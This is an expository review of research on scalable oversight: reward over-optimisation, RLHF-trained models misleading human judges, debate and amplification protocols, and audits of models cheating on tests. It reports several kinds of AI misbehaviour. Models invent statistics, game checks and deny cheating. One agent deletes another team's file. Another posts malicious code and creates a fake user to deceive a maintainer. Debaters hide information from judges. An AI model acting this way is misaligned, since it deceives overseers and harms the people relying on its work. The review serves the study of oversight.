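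The buyers were probably right that the machine cooled their rooms, but their reviews gave no sign that they knew how much cooling they were losing. Wentworth's example therefore still supports his point, but less strongly. It also gives a reason to be careful about measurement, because two well-informed people agreed in advance on a test that turned out to measure mostly something else.

### Delegating research on AI alignment

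No one has yet had to align an AI far more capable than people, so arguably no one is an expert at it. Leike plans to have AI systems do much of the alignment research while people judge the results, but Wentworth thinks the people would be the weak point.

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) compares people who want an AI to do their alignment research with the client in a comic video who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that this is impossible. A client like that also can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud, so a similar judge of an AI's research would reward bad work as readily as good. And since the client doesn't notice the failure, they have no reason to try again.

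Wentworth gives the example of someone who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. A colleague inspects the model's internal activity and reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. All three overlook that the model was only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be harder to spot than this one.

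His remedy is for the client to learn more about the subject. He thinks even partial knowledge helps, so he isn't arguing that only full experts can benefit from delegation. A reviewer of the essay thought he still gave too little weight to the fact that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer believed cautious people could get some value from delegation by moving one step at a time and thinking for a long time about each proposal.

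Leike, now at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people first need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. At that stage, they don't have to judge superhuman research. He says they will be able to read and understand the system's work because it is in their own field. If people could eventually have solved alignment themselves, such a system could solve it too.

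He admits that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear measure of success, made little progress, and doesn't really know why. Wentworth would also question whether this is anyone's own field. He distinguishes between knowing how to make current models behave and knowing how to align something much smarter than people, and he thinks the judges need the second kind of knowledge.

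Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that how well people can judge alignment research depends on the type of research. Some of it has a numerical target, such as reducing how often a model cheats, and is fairly easy to judge. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science. Researchers have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test an interpretation by checking its predictions. People have a good record of judging work like this in physics and biology.

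Conceptual research is harder to judge. It includes working out how an AI might become dangerous, choosing an overall strategy, and arguing that a particular system is safe. Until someone finds a way to test such ideas, researchers can only think about them and argue. Carlsmith, a philosopher, compares this with philosophy and political debate, where disagreements tend to last. Leike wrote in 2022 that alignment researchers largely disagreed about whether any given piece of conceptual work was real progress.

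Conceptual work can become testable later. For example, early proposals for helping human judges were only arguments until people tested them in experiments. Carlsmith therefore hopes that AI systems will first do a huge amount of experimental work, including experiments on how to judge research, and that people can use the results to assess the conceptual work.

AI systems can already compete with people when the goal is to improve a numerical score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and scored each method with existing tests. For comparison, 28 researchers averaging two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight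 hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven.

The researchers were at a disadvantage because they couldn't see a score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. They also started some of the agents from a human proposal, and those agents did no better than the ones that chose their own direction. People had chosen the tests, but once good tests exist, an experienced person's sense of which idea is promising may add little.

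They would also have to decide what all the test results mean together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the tasks that people judge badly. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI the opportunity to cause a disaster to see whether it would, so they have to test for related things, such as honesty, and work out from many results how likely the AI is to be dangerous.

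Several tests, like repeated searches for flaws in a program, can add up to strong evidence, but only if they don't all miss the same thing. Suppose an AI is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that a safe AI always passes each of three tests while a dangerous one passes each 20% of the time. If the tests miss danger independently, an AI that passes all three has about a 0.8% chance of being dangerous. If they share a mistaken assumption, so that a dangerous AI that passes one passes them all, the chance is about 17%. The results look the same in both cases, so a judge can tell which case applies only by understanding how the tests could fail. For an AI unlike any before it, there may be nobody who understands that.

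In most sciences, later work corrects mistakes like this. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted as the carrier of light until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity forced physicists to give it up. With a powerful AI, people might discover their mistake only after releasing the system.

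## What training against a fallible judge produces

People who write conference papers or make air conditioners have few chances to learn what gets past reviewers and buyers, while an AI system in training has a great many chances to learn what gets past its judge. On a hard task, most of the system's attempts are wrong, and training makes it produce more of whatever the judge accepts. Either of these facts can cause a judge who is good enough for ordinary work to fail.

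### When correct answers are rare

The generation-verification gap that Song and colleagues defined depends on the share of accepted answers that are correct. If $p$ is the share of a system's attempts that are correct, $t$ the chance that the judge accepts a correct one, and $f$ the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one, that share is

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

A judge might accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 attempts are correct, the judge accepts 90 of those and 180 of the 900 wrong ones, so 33% of the accepted answers are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are correct, the same judge, with no loss of skill, accepts 9 of them and 198 wrong ones, so the share falls to about 4%.

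Letting the system keep trying until the judge accepts something doesn't help. Write $A$ for the chance that the judge accepts any given attempt, which is the bottom line of the formula. The chance that the first accepted answer is a correct one is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-A)^{k-1}\,pt = \frac{pt}{A}$$

which is the same share as before. When 1% of attempts are correct, this judge accepts something after about five tries on average, and 96% of the time it is wrong.

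Hard tasks therefore need judges who very rarely accept a wrong answer. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those. For half of the accepted answers to be correct, the judge can accept at most 0.9% of the wrong ones. For nine in ten to be correct, the limit is about 0.1%. Rejecting correct answers matters much less. If a judge accepted only 9% of the correct answers and 0.1% of the wrong ones, almost half of the accepted answers would still be correct, though the system would need about 530 attempts to get one accepted.

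In the online discussion of Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a participant who is evidently Leike makes the same point about judging alignment research. He says more computing can make up for the good proposals a judge misses, but not for the bad ones they accept. He thinks people without AI help probably can't screen out bad proposals strictly enough, though he isn't sure they would fail with the first systems able to do useful research.

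Another participant imagines that $2^{200}$ possible proposals look promising to a reviewer and that $2^{100}$ of them are correct. A system that picked at random from the promising ones would almost never find a correct one. One reply is that the same count applies to human researchers, who do better because they don't pick at random from everything that sounds convincing. That seems right, because how often a system's proposals are correct depends on how it arrives at them, and we can learn little about that by counting possible texts. But a system that has learned only to look promising is in a worse position than one that learned from the way careful researchers think.

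### How training changes the judge's error rate

Training can raise $f$, which the formula treats as fixed, even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose that of every 100 answers a model gives, 10 are correct and the judge accepts 9 of them. Of the 90 wrong answers, 72 have flaws the judge can see and 18 have flaws it can't, so the judge accepts 20% of the wrong answers.

Training makes the kinds of answer the judge rejects rarer. If they disappear and the accepted kinds stay in the same proportions to each other, 9 of every 27 answers are correct. The share of correct answers rises from 10% to 33%, but the judge's approval rate rises from 27% to 100%, because every remaining wrong answer has a flaw the judge can't see.

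The model can also get worse. Perhaps an answer with an invented statistic impresses the judge slightly more than a correct answer that admits some doubt. Training then favours the invented statistic for as long as it continues. To restrain this, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that training maximises

$$\text{average score} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

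Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and $\lambda$ sets how much that costs. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original chance of answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is its score, the best the model can do is to give each answer a chance proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the judge gives 1 to the correct answers they accept, 1.1 to the answers with hidden flaws and 0 to everything they reject. The original mix then changes as follows:

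| Drift penalty $\lambda$ | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 10% |
| 1 | 52% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 93% | 25% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 6% |

As the penalty weakens, approval keeps rising, but correctness rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Someone who saw only the approval column would have no reason to stop weakening the penalty.

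### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. They needed to know the true score at every stage, which would have taken an enormous number of human judgements, so they let a "gold" reward model play the part of the human judge. Other reward models learned from its verdicts, and the researchers then optimised answers against those. The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, its change followed the curve

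$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on things such as the size of the reward model. On this curve the improvement peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and has entirely gone at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times as far out. The decline didn't depend on reinforcement learning. It also appeared when the researchers left the model alone, drew many answers and let the reward model pick the best.

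Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) reported the same rise and fall in methods that adjust a model directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The study had no gold score, so it used GPT-4's preferences instead. The earlier curve still fitted well. Correcting for the well-known tendency to reward long answers did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

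Developers would like to know how many extra human comparisons it takes to postpone the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect.

Gao's experiments treat the gold model as right by definition, so they measure only how far a reward model departs from the judge it learned from. A human judge can also be wrong, and a system might learn to exploit those errors too. This is harder because the system is trained against the reward model rather than the person, so it would have to find outputs that fool both.

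### Learning to convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for difficult coding problems. They trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their judges, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

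People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question. Ten students with experience of programming had ten minutes per program and could run it. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the judges' verdicts a lot:

| Task | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
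|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin flip. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the judges weren't making less effort. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One judge wrote that they agreed because of the statistics, which the model had made up. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own simple tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

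These results need a large qualification because of how the model was trained. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that training had cut each passage to roughly a tenth of its length. In about 87% of cases, what remained did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could not learn to answer correctly. Because the reward models were never given the passage, nothing rewarded the model for being right.

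Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used general chat preferences, but restored the passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, though its accuracy did not fall as its score rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. In the original programming experiment, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

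*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long texts. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people given three minutes can't check a long text either.

The critics are right that the question-answering results don't show what RLHF normally does to a model that can find the answer. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. The faulty set-up may be closer than the corrected one to a task at which nobody is an expert. The judge can't check the answer in such a task, and if the system can't find the right one, it can only learn to sound right.

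### When demonstrations and comparisons are both unreliable

Fallible judges may also be poor at showing a system what to do. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, trained large models in two stages, both with unreliable supervision. In the first, a small model supplied error-filled demonstrations of mathematics, database queries and safe answers to requests. In the second, another small model chose between pairs of the large model's answers.

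Imitation worked fairly well. The larger model did better than the small one it copied, as the student models in Burns and colleagues' study had, but much worse than when it learned from correct demonstrations. The researchers then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With a fallible judge, DPO added little or nothing and sometimes made the model worse, though it did improve the model when the judge was always right.

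The drift penalty explains much of this. With a weak penalty, the model learned to exploit the small judge's mistakes. A strong penalty prevented that but also stopped the model from changing enough to unlearn the errors it had copied from the demonstrations. When the comparisons were unreliable, only a narrow range of penalties improved the model at all.

Ye and colleagues got better results from the same kind of comparison by using it to correct the demonstrations. They split the demonstrations in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model write new answers for the half it hadn't seen. The judge compared each new answer with the old demonstration, and the researchers replaced up to 15% of the demonstrations per round with answers the judge preferred. They then trained a fresh model on the improved set, which prevented it from building on tricks that an earlier version had found.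 This method can work even with a poor judge, as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. When the researchers replaced demonstrations without using the judge, the model got worse, so the judgements helped even when they were unreliable.

The researchers also tried it with people who had one or two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. Asked to explain random forests, a machine learning method, one person wrote that a random forest is a forest that doesn't appear on maps. Another person later chose the model's correct explanation over this one. Correcting the demonstrations again beat DPO, which improved the model quickly under a weak penalty and then levelled off. The researchers suspect that comparing these everyday answers was still fairly easy under time pressure, so this is a mild test. They did not try RLHF with a separate reward model,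 which might behave differently.

### From approval to checked results

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, called the reward model, which predicts what human raters tend to like, "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Pleasing raters isn't the same as solving the problem, and developers can't train against the reward model for long before the model being trained learns to exploit its flaws. Karpathy added that nobody had convincingly trained a language model at scale on real rewards in an open domain, because an equivalent of winning a game is so hard to find there.

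Developers have since done this extensively in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. They can train a model for much longer against such a check than against a judge's impression. Karpathy's other examples, such as summarising an article or telling a joke, still have no objective score. But Motwani and colleagues' story-writing model improved by training on an AI's comparisons, which suggests that a model can still learn something useful from a judge without such a score.

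A program that checks results is a fallible judge too. It might confirm that an agent has found a password hidden in a computer system but be unable to detect whether the agent broke in or looked up the answer. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 leading models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but honestly solved the task only 26.1% of the time, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of skill. Strict warnings cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system itself. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that in the same month the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five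 of the leading models it tested on such tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

More recent results on everyday tasks vary widely by developer. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon, one of Google's newest models, cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

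Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes more than tampering with a score. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system and deleted a large file that another team was using.

The low rates are good evidence that modern training does not inevitably produce such frequent cheating. They are weaker evidence that the best models no longer prioritise the score over the result, since a test counts only the cheating its designers recognise. Models may also behave better when there are signs that they are being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Paul Christiano's view that AI systems already adjust to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

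Christiano said this at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports that he also told the audience there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Field, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, both object that RLHF gives a system a reason to get a high score, which isn't the same as teaching it to help people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation, then created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable.

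In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. The audits support the first part of his argument, that models trained to score well find ways to do so without doing the task. They don't measure how likely such a model is to seek power over people or to succeed in gaining it, and his estimate depends on both.

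### Fresh judgements, drift penalties and better judges

Defenders of human feedback reply that developers don't have to train for months against a fixed reward model. In the 2017 experiments, people kept comparing new clips while the system learned, and the endless rallies in Pong appeared when the researchers removed those new comparisons. If a system finds something that the reward model overrates, people mark it down, and the reward model learns from the correction.

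Collecting fresh comparisons from the judge works well against the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, in which the reward model departs from the judge's preferences. It does nothing about flaws the judge can't see. In the example with 18 hidden flaws per 100 answers, fresh comparisons would make the reward model better at predicting that the judge will approve of the flawed answers.

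Drift penalties also limit the damage from those flaws, but they make it harder to learn tasks that nobody can do. Suppose a correct answer starts with a one-in-a-million chance and scores 1, while everything else scores 0. The correct answer reaches a 50% chance only when $\lambda$ falls to about 0.07. In the earlier table, correctness was already declining at 0.1. A penalty strict enough to protect a system from its judge's mistakes could therefore also stop it from learning to answer correctly. Developers also need some correct answers to find the best setting for $\lambda$, though they may be able to use easier problems for that.

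Better judges avoid this trade-off. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true results instead of imitated human verdicts, the models were right more often and misled people much less when they were wrong. In the discussion of Leike's essay, Christiano argues that fooling people is clearly easier than doing good work if they judge quickly, but he thinks good work soon becomes easier if they take a long time and well-informed critics point out the flaws. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduces a later interview with him by saying that better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

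But a judge doesn't have to catch every flaw for training to go well. In the table, training went wrong because the judge scored flawed answers at 1.1 and correct ones at 1. If help let the judge notice just enough to score the flawed answers at 0.9, then with $\lambda$ at 0.05 the model would be correct 79% of the time instead of 6%.

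## How a judge with little time and memory can be helped

Helping a judge notice slightly more can change the result of training, but the help has to suit someone who can read only a small part of the work. Researchers have proposed three main ways to help, and one example can illustrate them all.

Suppose an AI writes a 400-page report for a city and concludes that a tram line would cost less over 30 years than a bus line. A city official has an afternoon to judge it. The conclusion is wrong because the AI assumed in chapter 3 that trams would run 20 hours a day but budgeted in chapter 11 for only 14 hours of drivers' pay. Neither page looks wrong by itself, but budgeting for all 20 hours would make the bus line cheaper.

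### Splitting the task

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called iterated amplification, in which a person works with several copies of an AI assistant. To judge the tram report, the official might ask one copy what each line would cost to build, another what each would cost to run, and a third what could go wrong, then combine the answers. The assistant learns through training to give the combined answer on its own. The official then repeats the process with copies of the improved assistant.

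At first the assistant answers at random, so the official has to answer questions alone. The official can answer small ones, such as how many hours a day the trams run, and the assistant learns to answer those. Next, the official asks the assistant for the running hours and the paid hours and compares the two answers. Once the assistant has learned to make this comparison, it can help with the larger question of running costs.

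Nobody has to read the whole report. If every question splits into five, four rounds of splitting produce 625 small questions, each covering less than a page of it. The official doesn't go through all 625, because by then the assistant can answer the questions one level down without splitting them. Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so they need the person less often.

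The method works as long as a person with several copies of the assistant does better than one copy alone. Even a 10% improvement gives the assistant something to learn. The method also needs no measured result, because the official applies their own standards, such as how much disruption they would accept to save $10 million, when they combine the answers. But Christiano and colleagues tested the method only on computational puzzles that a program could split, so their experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks.

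### Using one assistant to judge the next

In recursive reward modelling, the approach Leike hopes will work for harder tasks, the person remains a judge. The official first trains an assistant on jobs that are easy to judge, such as summarising a chapter, checking a sum or listing the assumptions behind a forecast. They then use it to judge a second AI, which writes whole reports. The second AI could help to judge a third with a harder job, such as planning the city's whole transport system.

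The assistant in the amplification experiments learns to imitate the team's answers. Recursive reward modelling uses reinforcement learning instead, so the system isn't limited to methods that the official and the assistants know. Leike and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a fantasy novel. Reading and judging a whole novel takes the user a lot of time, but assistants could summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel.

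The list of things to check has to be complete. If no assistant checks the passenger forecasts, the report-writing AI can choose whatever figures help its score. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose the list and another look for omissions, which should help if the second AI can recognise what the first one missed.

They also leave open whether mistakes accumulate from one system to the next, which could be a serious problem for iterated amplification too. Suppose an answer depends on five smaller ones, each right 95% of the time, and is wrong if any of them is wrong. The combined answer is then right 77% of the time. If an assistant learns to answer at that level and the official combines five of its answers, the result is right only 28% of the time. The official can prevent some of these errors by noticing when answers conflict and asking again.

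### Two AIs argue before a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose having two AIs compete to persuade the judge. Each AI answers the question, then they take turns making short statements. The judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. One AI's win is the other's loss, and both learn by playing many debates, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. After training, people can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

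In the tram example, a defender argues that trams are cheaper and a critic disagrees. The critic says the estimate of running costs is too low. The defender lists the costs of power, maintenance and staff, and the critic disputes the staff costs. After another exchange, they disagree only about whether the drivers' pay covers all the hours the trams run. The critic shows the official one line from chapter 3 and one from chapter 11, and the official can see who is right.

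The debate is short because it follows one line of argument. The critic needs to find only one flaw, and a defender who switches arguments halfway through loses. Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an AI's best strategy is to tell the truth from the start, because a strong opponent would expose anything else. The two AIs may also agree, so neither has to defend a false answer.

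### Why debate could reach PSPACE

When one AI proposes a solution and a person checks it, the problems they can solve resemble NP. A debate adds replies, and replies to those replies. The AI that speaks first can force a win if

$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2 \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Here $q$ is the question, the $x$'s are the statements in order, and $H$ is the judge's quick check, which gives 1 if the first AI wins. In words, the first AI has an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, it has an answer, and so on until the judge approves. Irving and colleagues point out that perfectly played debates can settle every problem in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. It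 includes all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much harder problems.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose the defender says there are 78,499. The defender has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. The critic picks a half with a wrong figure, and the defender divides it again. After 20 turns only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one test, whereas counting the primes directly would have taken a million tests. For all numbers of up to 300 digits, the debate would take about 1,000 turns.

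The same method works for any long computation that uses little memory. The defender writes down what the memory contains halfway through, which is possible because the memory is small. The critic says which half contains a mistake, and they keep halving that part until they disagree about one step. A computer with $n$ bits of memory has roughly $2^n$ possible states, and if it repeats a state, it loops forever. A computation that finishes therefore takes at most about $2^n$ steps, so about $n$ halvings are enough.

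In theory, iterated amplification can also reach PSPACE, by splitting questions instead of arguing about them. Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modelling with the same kind of back-and-forth formula. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because real AIs don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms. But the results suggest that a judge's limited time and memory need not limit what they can supervise.

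### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how much of a debate the judge has to read. They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The defender writes down the output of every gate. The critic then gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, looks up the gate's output and two inputs, and checks them. For a circuit with $s$ gates, the judge reads at most about

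$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. With a million gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 in all. With a billion gates, the total is 33.

This result is directly relevant to the worry about human memory. Twenty of the 23 bits only identify the gate, so the judge has three values to compare and doesn't have to remember anything about the other 999,999 gates. For instance, if a gate should give 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the defender wrote 1 for inputs of 1 and 0, the critic wins.

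Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the answer depends on every bit of an $n$-bit input, the judge has to read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. For a million-bit input, that minimum is about 20. They conclude that about 20 bits are enough however complex the problem is, but their method would take 43 if the circuit needed a trillion gates, which is still very few.

The method requires a judge who knows the circuit and can check a gate without error. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the defender can work out every gate and the critic can find any mistake. The calculation counts only what the judge reads, not the work of understanding it. To use this method on the tram report, somebody would first have to break the whole argument into tiny steps that the official accepts as the right way to compare trams and buses. A step such as "this passenger forecast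 is reasonable" is much harder to check than a gate.

People can be poor judges even of short debates. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems true. They also imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters could narrow the dispute to one small inference, and a person can sometimes check its logic without knowing what the words mean. Irving and colleagues admit this will probably leave readers uneasy.

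Irving has since pointed out that systematic human bias can make debate fail whatever its rules. Debate is a fast way to reach the conclusion that people would reach if they could check every step. If their judgements are biased, that conclusion may be wrong. His example is people being too optimistic about new AI safety schemes.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out every step may also be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own calculation can be short while the version people could check is too long to produce. The debaters then have to explore the long version one branch at a time, and the critic has to know which branch contains the mistake.

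In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they noticed while people were debating physics questions. A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that neither side knows which one is wrong. This is called an obfuscated argument.

Suppose the defender of the tram report splits its conclusion into 1,000 claims that all have to be true, and one is false. The critic has learned from hundreds of other projects that a tram line like this one never pays for itself, so it knows there is a mistake but not where. If it challenges a claim at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one. Otherwise the judge checks a true claim and sides with the defender. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because an honest defender might also make 1,000 claims, and a dishonest critic could insist that one of them must be wrong.

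Barnes and Christiano use the number RSA-2048 as a simple illustration. Tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater could argue that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The dishonest physics arguments they studied were harder to tell from honest ones.

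They also describe how to make such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. After enough repetitions, either the answer was right or the debater has several useful false claims that nobody has challenged.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it fail. This is a serious restriction, because an expert can be justifiably confident about many things without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano think the restriction applies to iterated amplification as well as debate.

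### Making the defender find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) responds by changing the critic's task. The defender, called the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and the critic, called the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The defender then chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither AI can find a mistake in the probabilities, the critic wins.

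In the RSA-2048 example, the critic could give each of the two claims a 50% probability. The defender doesn't know where the factors are either, so it can't show that one of the probabilities should be higher. The dishonest argument fails without anyone finding a factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest critic can beat a dishonest defender on average with not much more computation than the defender uses.

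An honest defender can win too, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in the probabilities. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 independent claims to be true. If each claim has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has an 82% chance. If the critic gives each claim 96% instead, the conclusion falls to 44%, making it more likely false than true. To rebut the critic, the defender would have to show that some estimate is 3 points too low, which is hard to do.

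The judge will therefore reject some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they need stability "only for usefulness, not safety", because the critic can still defeat a false argument that isn't stable. Rejecting some correct arguments seems acceptable in many cases, since people rarely judge anything to within three percentage points. In code review, the defender would have to supply enough tests that the code probably works even if each test is weak evidence. But if every argument for an important result is unstable, debate can't confirm it.

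The 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem caused by its definition of stability, which the 2026 version corrects. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the critic may still lose on a particular one. Another weakness is that the critic's winning strategy depends on which strategy the defender has chosen.

### Arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses. In its version of debate, the critic either picks a smaller claim to challenge or shows that the defender's argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case the defender loses.

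One of their examples would fit a chapter of the tram report. Suppose the official will accept a claim if most of the 99 published studies on the subject are correct and support it. The defender says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who challenges one at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of exposing a mistake, and ten random challenges would expose one about 94% of the time.

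If the defender says that only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, one mistake is enough to overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rule, the critic can win by pointing out how narrow the majority is. The defender therefore has to look for an argument with more room for error.

When studies themselves depend on smaller claims, the critic's chance of reaching a mistake falls with each level. If the critic has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking the claim that contains the mistake at each of three levels, one debate exposes a false claim at least 1 time in 64. About 190 repeated debates would expose it 95% of the time. If each claim split into 99 smaller ones, a full check would cover about 970,000 claims.

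Li and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds for each individual question, and that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. However, their method covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate. They also prove that no method can do much better on these problems if its only information about human judgement is the answers people give. To go further, researchers would have to learn something about how people's judgements relate to one another, such as where their mistakes tend to occur.

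### What else the judge learns

A debater can influence a judge even when the verdict is right. If the tram really is cheaper, the defender could prove this with examples from many cities, choosing only those that bought their trams from one manufacturer. Everything it said would be true, but the official might still come away favouring that manufacturer.

Holland, Zhu and Xue study a mathematical version of this problem in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). In the debates they analyse, the defender must report a series of probabilities, and the rules allow small errors. The defender can therefore shift its reports slightly to convey information unrelated to the question, with little risk of losing. Each shift conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

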